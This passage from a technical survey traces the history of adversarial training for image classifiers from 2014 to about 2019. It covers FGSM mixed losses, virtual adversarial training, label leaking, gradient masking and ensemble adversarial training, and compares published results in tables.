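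The clean weight α and the budget ε appear in the penalty only as the product (1 − α)ε. When the budget is small, raising α therefore has the same effect as lowering ε. For example, training with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.02 has the same effect as training with α = 0 (no clean loss) and ε = 0.01.

Minimising a gradient penalty directly requires second derivatives. Ororbia and colleagues showed that training on a mixture of clean and adversarial losses avoids this. The difference between the weight gradients at x′ and at x, divided by ε, approximates the weight gradient of ‖∇ₓL‖₁. Steps 2 and 4 already compute both gradients. Leaving out the derivative of the sign function does not make the approximation worse, because the exact derivative of ‖∇ₓL‖₁ also holds the signs fixed.

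The estimate can be far off for large budgets. In the 784-pixel linear model, with weights of ±0.02, a clean logit of 2 and α = 0.5, the two versions of the loss are:

| ε | Exact mixed loss | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 8/255 | 0.163 | 0.156 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.220 |
| 0.25 | 1.092 | 0.361 |

At ε = 0.25, the budget that Goodfellow's group used on MNIST, the estimate is a third of the true value. The classifier is linear and FGSM is the best possible attack on it, so all of the error comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. The loss rises at a rate of 0.12 per unit decrease in the logit at the clean image and 0.87 at the attacked one, but the estimate uses 0.12 throughout. In a deep network, the logits can also curve as the input changes, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

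Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the linear approximation on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one convolutional network, some with gradient penalties and some on equal mixtures of clean and single-step adversarial examples, and varied the strength of each method. Corresponding penalties and mixtures gave nearly identical curves for accuracy, vulnerability and average gradient size. Training against a seven-step attack gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. The linear approximation should work well for changes that small, so the results are little evidence of how well it works for larger ones.

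*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested the gradient penalty on ImageNet at a budget three times as large, 4/255. A Swin Transformer, a modern image network, trained only on clean images with the penalty reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 60% of the computation of training with a three-step attack. A first-order method can therefore provide most of the robustness of adversarial training at this budget, at least for this network.

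Simon-Gabriel's group also corrected the 2014 estimate of how vulnerability grows with image size. The formula εmn assumes a fixed average weight m, but standard initialisation makes the weights shrink as 1/√n, so the effect of an attack grows only as √n. Networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images followed this rule, and sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the growth. The gradients stayed much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened during training, so a network can keep the penalty low on its training images and still be sensitive on others.

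### The MNIST results

Goodfellow's group tested the mixed loss only on maxout networks, using a version of MNIST that gives them no information about the pixels' positions.

| Units per layer | Mixed loss | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | no | 0.94% |
| 240 | yes | 0.84% |
| 1,600 | no | 1.14% |
| 1,600 | yes | 0.782% (mean of five runs) |

The smaller network's improvement is ten images out of 10,000, which could easily be due to chance. The larger network gives better evidence. It overfit slightly with ordinary training, but with the mixed loss its test error was 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in a fifth. The group had also changed the rule for when to stop training. Because the error on clean validation images had levelled off, they used the error on adversarial validation images to choose the number of passes through the data, then retrained on all 60,000 images. The average test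 error of 0.782% was the best published result for this version of MNIST, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of a generative model.

The network also became more resistant to FGSM, and its error at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the attack succeeded, the network's average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

Adversarial examples also transferred between the two networks. Those made on the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained one an error of 19.6%, and those made on the adversarially trained network gave the ordinary one an error of 40.9%. The first figure is slightly higher than the 17.9% from attacking the trained network directly, which is odd because an attack using a model's own gradients should work better than one using another model's. One possible cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become unreliable for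 finding nearby inputs that still fool it. The gap is too small to establish this, and the group reported no multi-step attack on the network that could have tested it.

As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on inputs with random noise of the same maximum size. The network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and the one trained with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε had an error rate of 90.4%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so noise rarely produces a difficult input and can even lower the loss. They compare adversarial training to picking out the hardest of the noisy inputs.

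They had less success perturbing the hidden layers, although Szegedy's group had found that this regularised best. Where the activations had no upper limit, the network made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Perturbing the last hidden layer caused underfitting, because only a linear classifier remained above it. A linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different labels, whereas a network with enough hidden units can.

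### Training on adversarial examples alone

Several groups reworked the method in 2015, and most dropped the clean loss. Huang's group regarded the mixed loss as a heuristic and replaced it with the same min-max problem that Mądry's group used in 2017. They approximated the worst-case input with one gradient step under an L2 limit and trained only on the result.

They compared the two methods under single-step L2 attacks, with a budget of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. These are the results for convolutional networks with dropout:

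| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 99.2% | 53.2% | 88.1% | 48.0% |
| Mixed loss | 99.4% | 90.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples only | 99.3% | 96.3% | 86.4% | 76.0% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the clean loss, which seems to improve robustness without hurting clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained their method on L2 perturbations, the kind used in these tests, whereas Goodfellow's method uses the sign of the gradient. Removing the clean loss at a fixed budget also doubles the gradient penalty, according to the first-order formula. A fair test would have required tuning the budget separately for each method.

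Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived almost the same algorithm from robust optimisation. Each training step takes one gradient step to find an approximate worst-case image and another to update the weights on that image alone. They describe the mixed loss as a special case of their algorithm, but this is strictly true only when α = 0.

Shaham and colleagues' method raised clean accuracy even though its loss had no clean term. With L∞ perturbations, accuracy rose from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10. The retrained networks also correctly classified 80% and 65%, respectively, of a fixed set of adversarial images that had all fooled the original networks. On a harder test, with new adversarial examples made for the retrained networks, they also found an improvement, but only with FGSM.

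In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) linearised the inner maximisation for a general Lp limit on the perturbation. This gave a gradient penalty, in which ε times a norm of the input gradient is added to the clean loss. FGSM is the L∞ case. They preferred L2 because its penalty treats all directions in the input space alike. Their program trained on the perturbed images instead of computing the penalty. On the same version of MNIST, the L2 method reduced the original maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for Goodfellow's method. For a convolutional maxout network, the error was 0.45% with neither method, 0.41% with FGSM and 0.39% with L2, so the two methods differed by only two images.

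Lyu and colleagues tested robustness with random Gaussian noise. They also estimated that noise would very rarely produce an adversarial example, and called worries about the danger to machine learning "somewhat over cautious". That estimate is relevant to natural errors but not to a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose perturbations at random.

### Virtual adversarial training

All these methods need the correct label to compute the loss that the attack raises. Miyato's group removed this requirement by attacking the model's own prediction. Their perturbation r is the one, within an L2 budget, that most changes the predicted probabilities p. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The training loss for a labelled image is

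$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x + r)\big)$$

with λ = 1 in their experiments. The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second asks only that the prediction stay the same nearby, whether or not it is correct, so it also works for images without labels. They called the method virtual adversarial training, because the model's prediction stands in for the true label.

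The divergence has its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction for r. The method instead moves the image a tiny distance in a random direction and computes the gradient at that point. This gradient points closer than the random direction did to the direction in which the divergence curves most sharply. Rescaling it to length ε gives the perturbation. Repeating the procedure would bring the direction closer to the true maximum, but one round was enough in the experiments. A full update takes at most three pairs of forward and backward passes.

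Miyato's group compared the methods on MNIST, again treating the pixels as an unordered list. They tuned each method's budget on validation images and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Training | Clean test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1.11% |
| Random perturbation | 0.843% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 0.788% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 0.708% |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.637% |

Random noise alone gave more than four-fifths of the improvement in clean error that L∞ adversarial training gave. Goodfellow's group had reported that noise did not reproduce the regularising effect, so their claim about clean error looks too strong, although their FGSM results show that noise does not improve robustness. The best budget for clean error may also be smaller than the one Goodfellow's group used. Miyato's group searched only between 0.05 and 0.1 for the L∞ attack, and Lyu's group got a lower error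 with 0.1 than with 0.25 on its convolutional network.

The gains were larger when few images had labels. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, virtual adversarial training had an error of 2.33%, while an ordinary network trained on the labelled digits had 21.98%. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the error fell from 43.21% to 24.63%. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) combined a later version of the method with a term that rewards confident predictions, and got the best results at the time for learning from partly labelled data on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

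## 2016: Mixed clean and adversarial batches on ImageNet

The experiments of 2014 and 2015 used small images, many of them handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the mixed loss to train Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. They trained it on 50 machines, each processing 32 images at a time, for about 150,000 steps. The trained network classified images altered by a single-step attack almost as accurately as clean ones, but multi-step attacks still defeated it.

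### The batch and its loss

One training step goes as follows:

1. Read a batch of m images.
2. Attack k of them with a single-step method, using the current weights.
3. Replace those k images with their adversarial versions and leave the other m − k clean.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the resulting batch.

The 2016 method includes each image as either a clean or an adversarial example, so the batch stays the same size, whereas Goodfellow's 2014 method trains on both versions of every image. If half the images in the batch are adversarial, a training step takes about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one, compared with twice as much for the 2014 method.

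The loss for the batch is

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(\theta, x'_i, y_i)\Big)$$

where λ is the weight of one adversarial example relative to one clean example. Kurakin and colleagues used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. The clean images then have a total weight of 16 and the adversarial ones 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, so adversarial examples carry 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the loss. The clean weight α is therefore 0.77, compared with 0.5 in the 2014 experiments.

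### Batch normalisation and random budgets

Unlike the small networks in the earlier experiments, Inception v3 uses batch normalisation. During training, it subtracts each activation's mean over the current batch and divides the result by the standard deviation. After training, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains, the network uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, so its output for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

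Kurakin's group found it important to put clean and adversarial examples in the same batch, but did not say why. The likely reason is that separate batches would make training differ from testing. Suppose that a unit's average activation is 0 on clean images and 1 on adversarial ones. With separate batches, batch normalisation would centre both groups at zero, removing this difference before it reached the later layers. The fixed mean used after training would be about 0.5, so clean images would be shifted down and adversarial images up, which the later layers had not been trained to handle. Mixed batches would have a mean near 0.5 during training too.

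Clean and adversarial images produce different batch normalization statistics. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reports clearly different running means and variances for two ImageNet networks, one trained only on clean images and the other only on adversarial ones. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) finds a smaller gap than earlier work claimed, similar to the gap between clean images and images with the same amount of noise. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) kept separate batch statistics for clean and adversarial images.

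Networks trained with one fixed perturbation budget ε became robust only to that ε, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new value for every adversarial example. They took the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at 16 on the 0–255 scale. This distribution favours small perturbations, with an average of about 5.8 and 72% of draws below 8.

### How much of the batch to attack

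The group varied k from 0 to 32. For both training and testing, it used a single gradient step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The second column below gives the adversarial share of the loss, assuming λ stayed at 0.3.

| k | Adversarial share | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
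| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first few adversarial examples. Including four in a batch of 32 more than doubled adversarial accuracy at ε = 16 without reducing clean accuracy. Robustness stopped improving once about half the batch was adversarial, but clean accuracy kept falling, so the group chose k = 16 adversarial examples per batch. The test used the same attack as training, so the plateau doesn't show whether clean examples help or hurt robustness to stronger attacks.

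On ImageNet, unlike on MNIST, adversarial training slightly raised the error on clean images. Kurakin's group suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a network overfits, but that ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their training images. They recommended adversarial training for models that overfit, or where security against attacks matters.

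### Single-step variants

The group compared FGSM with other attacks that also compute only one gradient:

- **Least-likely class.** The attack finds the class y_LL with the lowest predicted probability and lowers the loss for it: x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).
- **Random class.** The formula is the same, but the target class is random.
- **Predicted label.** This is FGSM with the network's own top class in place of the true label.
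- **Entropy.** The step makes the predicted probabilities more even, so that the network becomes less certain.
- **Normalised gradient.** The attack adds the gradient itself, rescaled to an L2 or L∞ norm of ε, instead of its sign.

They trained one network per attack, each for 90,000 steps. They tested the networks with FGSM, except for the two trained on normalised gradients, which they tested with the least-likely step.

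| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Entropy | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Least-likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Normalised gradient, L2 | 76.8% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
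| Normalised gradient, L∞ | 75.6% | 52.2% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

The random-class and least-likely steps gave the best combination of clean and robust accuracy, and the main experiments used the least-likely step. Training on that step alone also protected the network against the other single-step attacks. Random noise gave no protection, as in 2014.

The poor result for the predicted label is odd, because this attack is identical to FGSM on every image the network classifies correctly. The paper does not explain the result.

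The 2016 table is not a fair test of whether taking the sign matters, because the normalised-gradient perturbations were much smaller than the FGSM ones. An Inception v3 input has about 268,000 values, so an L2 perturbation of length 16 changes each one by only about 0.03 of a brightness level (root mean square), while FGSM at ε = 16 changes each by 16 levels. When Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) tested L2 attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, they corrected for this by multiplying the budget by the square root of the number of input values.

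*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejects the least-likely step and trains with FGSM because it found that FGSM did more damage to both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the least-likely step did more damage to the 2016 group's ordinary Inception v3. At ε = 16, it reduced accuracy to 29.5%, while FGSM reduced it to about 35% on a sample of 1,000 images. FGSM also has a defect as a training attack that is unrelated to its strength.

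### Label leaking

The network trained on FGSM images classified them more accurately than clean ones. In a longer run, its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8. So at least 6,000 of the 50,000 test images must have been misclassified when clean but classified correctly after the attack.

Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM's perturbation depends on the true label and is regular enough for a network to learn to recognise, so the network can infer the label from it. They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the one made without it.

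A network trained and tested with the least-likely step showed no such excess. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial images at ε = 8. The excess also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

The group then re-examined the MNIST classifier from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too. The effect was largest at ε = 0.3, where it leaked 79 labels out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused far more errors than that, which kept accuracy on adversarial examples below accuracy on clean ones.

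Their solution was to keep the true label out of the attack. They advised against using FGSM to measure robustness and recommended substituting the network's predicted label or using the label-free attack from virtual adversarial training. *PixelDefend* (2017) adopted both the predicted label and the random choice of ε for its adversarial training.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that leaving true labels out of the training attack does not always prevent the effect. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with least-likely steps, and it reached 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16. The test attack used the true labels but the training attack did not, so the network had no opportunity to learn how FGSM patterns correspond to labels.

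They proposed that the shape of the loss was the cause. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. The correlation became slightly negative when ε was between about 1 and 3. Where that happens, moving the image further in the direction that initially raised the loss lowers it instead. FGSM keeps following that direction, so it can make the image easier to classify.

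The evidence for this mechanism is thin because it comes from a small average effect over 128 images, at budgets well below 16. But the 2016 results contain a similar sign. With k = 16, accuracy under the least-likely step rose from 73.8% at ε = 2 to 76.1% at ε = 8, although a larger budget should not help the defender. Neither training nor testing used the true label to make these perturbations. Both mechanisms may contribute, and learning to recognise the label would explain why the excess on ImageNet was so large after training on FGSM.

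### Failure against multi-step attacks

The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps. It comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Starting at x₀ = x, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. The step size η was one brightness level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. This is a few more steps than a pixel needs to change by ε.

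The iterative least-likely method takes the same small steps towards the least likely class. Other papers call the basic iterative method I-FGSM. The form of PGD that Mądry's group made standard is the same attack with a random start.

Adversarial training on single steps gave almost no protection against either method:

| Attack | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single least-likely step | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
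| Iterative least-likely | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative least-likely | 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative least-likely | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Increasing the attack from one step to twenty, with the same budget of 16 and the same choice of target class, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.9% to 1.5%. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack used in training and often produces gradient masking instead of moving the decision boundary.

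The figures for the basic iterative method probably overstate the robustness of both networks. Dong and colleagues ran the same kind of attack for ten steps at ε = 16 on an ordinary Inception v3, and it succeeded on all 1,000 images they tried. The 25.9% accuracy in the 2016 test therefore seems to reflect a weakness in that version of the attack.

Kurakin's group also tried training on multi-step examples. This took much more computation, did not make the network robust and significantly reduced its clean accuracy. They thought much larger networks might be necessary. In their experiments, larger adversarially trained networks were more robust. Doubling the number of filters in every layer brought accuracy under single-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but no network came close to its clean accuracy under multi-step attacks.

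Replacing the ReLU units helped only against small perturbations. The best alternative was a unit whose output falls again for large inputs. It raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at ε = 2, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points and accuracy under the single-step attack at ε = 16 by about ten.

### Transfer between networks

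The failure would matter less if attackers could not compute the network's gradients and multi-step examples did not transfer between networks. Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between four ordinary networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third Inception v3 with different activation units, and Inception v4. They calculated the transfer rate using only images that the source network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack.

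The table averages their results at ε = 16. The last two columns cover the twelve pairs of different networks.

| Attack | Error on the source | Transfer rate | Error on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The attack that was most successful against the source network transferred worst to other networks. The group suggested that multi-step attacks overfit to the source network's exact weights. They concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice for a black-box attacker, and that adversarially trained networks have some indirect protection against multi-step attacks because those attacks transfer poorly.

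FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method is much smaller in the last column. An attacker who sends every altered image, without checking which ones fool the source, gains only about five points by using FGSM. The iterative least-likely attack does badly on either measure, since these networks already misclassify about 22% of clean images.

The group's earlier work on physical images gives some support to the overfitting explanation, because finely tuned perturbations were easier to destroy. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. For randomly chosen images at ε = 16, this restored the correct answer for 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples, 40.4% of the basic iterative ones and 72.2% of the iterative least-likely ones.

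The advice to black-box attackers soon became outdated. Dong and colleagues confirmed in 2017 that FGSM usually transfers better than the basic iterative method, and that more steps make the latter transfer worse. They then added momentum, so that each step follows a running sum of the normalised gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

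With μ = 1, all past gradients count equally, which keeps the direction more stable. For examples made on Inception v3 at ε = 16, Inception v4 misclassified 28.2% of those from FGSM, 22.8% of those from the basic iterative method, and 48.8% of those made with momentum. Inception v3 itself misclassified all the momentum examples, so an attacker no longer had to choose between success on the source network and transfer to other networks.

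Later tests also found that taking more steps can reduce transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tried them on twelve other models and defences. The average success rate was 29% for FGSM, 22% for the basic iterative method, 33% with momentum and 76% for the best of the newer gradient-based attacks. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that transfer also declines with more steps for models that combine sound and video, and that momentum only partly prevents this.

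The claim of indirect protection had another weakness, because all four networks in the 2016 transfer test had ordinary training. Na and colleagues made basic iterative examples on one adversarially trained 20-layer network and tested them on another, at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10. The second network was 28.5% accurate on these examples, compared with 82.7% on FGSM examples from the same source and 55.8% on iterative examples from an ordinary network. An attacker who trained a substitute in the same way as the target would therefore have done much better with the multi-step attack. This advantage was smaller in 110-layer networks, where examples from an adversarially trained source left accuracy at 73.2%, slightly above the 70.5% from an ordinary source.

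## 2017–2020: Gradient masking, multi-step training and stronger tests

The ImageNet network of 2016 resisted single-step attacks but not iterative ones. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) traced this to the training objective, which a network can satisfy without becoming robust.

### Two ways to minimise the same loss

Single-step training looks for weights that make the loss small at the images FGSM produces:

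$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\big]$$

A sufficiently flexible network can bring this average close to zero at two very different optima. At the first, the network is robust:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

No image within the budget has a high loss, so FGSM has nothing to find. At the second, which Tramèr's group calls degenerate, FGSM simply misses the harmful images:

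$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Suppose raising a single pixel by δ, up to a budget of 1, gives a loss of 4δ(1 − δ). The slope at the original image is 4, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full budget and reaches δ = 1, where the loss is zero. The maximum loss is 1, at δ = 0.5. An attack that moves in steps of 0.25 reaches this maximum in two steps and stays there because the slope is zero.

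The second, degenerate optimum exists because the weights determine both the loss at the altered image and the gradient used to choose that image. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. Each update treats the altered image as fixed, so gradient descent does not move the weights directly toward this optimum. But once the weights happen to make FGSM's images harmless, the loss is low and later updates do little to move the network away.

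This is a case of gradient masking. In their report on a 2017 contest between attacks and defences, Kurakin and colleagues write that masking breaks the attacker's optimiser but leaves the decision boundaries roughly where they were. The gradient may be zero or undefined, or it may point away from the nearest boundary.

### The curved loss near the data

Tramèr's group examined the Inception v3 network from 2016 and an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained in the same way, with least-likely steps of up to 16/256. For 1,000 test images, they divided the loss after one such step by the loss after an iterative attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. (They describe the step as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but then a fall to 7% would mean a better attack.)

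The single-step and multi-step perturbations also became less aligned, with their average cosine similarity falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so a flat loss surface did not explain why the single-step attack was weak. The group plotted the loss around individual images and found sharp bends very close to them. The gradient there reflected the bend and gave little information about where the loss was high further out.

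If the gradients mislead, an attacker may do better with another network's gradients. This table gives error rates at ε = 16/256, with the least-likely step throughout:

| Target network | Clean | Step from its own gradient | Best step from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
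| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

As expected, white-box attacks did far more damage to the ordinary networks than black-box attacks did, but black-box attacks did more damage to the adversarially trained networks. The 2014 maxout network had shown the same reversal, though by less than two points.

Learning to recognise the attack's pattern can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbations themselves had become less harmful. Inception v4, which had no adversarial training, had an error rate of 39.2% on examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% on examples made on the adversarially trained version. The effect doesn't require label leaking either. On MNIST, the group used the predicted label in FGSM instead of the true one, and the single step's share of the achievable loss still fell in all five architectures, to 0% or 1% in three of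 them.

### R+FGSM

If the misleading bend is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. R+FGSM first moves every pixel by α in a random direction and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(n), \quad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

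It is still a single-step attack, and in theory it is weaker than FGSM. With α = ε/2, which Tramèr and colleagues used, a pixel moves by the full ε if the random sign matches the gradient's sign and otherwise returns to its original value. About half the pixels therefore end up unchanged, and a linear loss would rise only half as much as under FGSM.

In practice the attack was stronger on all the ImageNet networks they tried. These are the error rates for the least-likely version:

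| Attack | v3, ordinary | v3, adversarial | ResNet v2, ordinary | ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient at the original image. This was not true of the Inception ResNet v2, whose gradients were still of some use to the attack.

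The group also trained a network on R+FGSM images from MNIST. After 100 passes through the data, it classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 18.0%. The random step alone therefore did not prevent the problem in this experiment.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr's group proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks that were trained beforehand and then frozen. These examples do not depend on the weights being trained, so training cannot weaken them. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, they are a reasonable substitute for the inner maximum.

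A training step on ImageNet went as follows:

1. Pick a source at random, either the network in training or one of the frozen ones.
2. Replace half of the batch with least-likely-step images made on that source, and leave the other half clean.
3. Take an ordinary training step on the mixed batch.

The objective is still a mixture of clean and adversarial losses. Because the frozen networks' gradients never change, they can be computed once for the whole training set, so an average step takes less computation than in standard single-step training. But *Gray-box Adversarial Training* points out that the frozen networks have to be trained first. Inception v3 also took longer to converge, at about 280 passes through the data compared with 187 in 2016.

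To test the result, the group made examples on three further networks with five attacks and recorded the worst error rate:

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
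| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Error under transferred attacks fell by about seven points for both architectures, while clean error rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third frozen network hardly helped, so most of the benefit seems to come from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of examples. Masking also decreased. The single step's share of the achievable loss rose from 7% to 13% and 18% in the two Inception v3 networks, and two gradient steps again did more damage than R+FGSM.

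The improvement did not extend to white-box attacks. The ensemble-trained network's error under the iterative least-likely attack and the randomised single step was about the same as the 2016 network's. Mądry and colleagues rejected the method as a white-box defence because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks. Kurakin and colleagues were right about the gradients near the data when they wrote that ensemble training "largely overcome[s]" gradient masking, but the training had not moved the decision boundaries far enough.

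The black-box results were accompanied by a theorem that bounds the error under a future attack if that attack is not too different from the ones used in training. Attackers can choose attacks that don't meet this condition. In the first round of the 2017 contest, where attackers could not see the defences, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries, with 95.3% average accuracy on deliberately easy images. The group then released the network, and most of the top final entries built on it. Of these, the entry with the best worst-case accuracy first made random changes to the image, and it kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack.

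Transfer attacks soon improved. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed that defended networks use different parts of an image to make predictions than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation tuned to one ordinary network transfers poorly to them. Dong, Pang and colleagues optimised each perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the image, which in practice only requires blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel before each step. Their best attack fooled eight defences, three of them ensemble-trained networks, 82% of the time on average.

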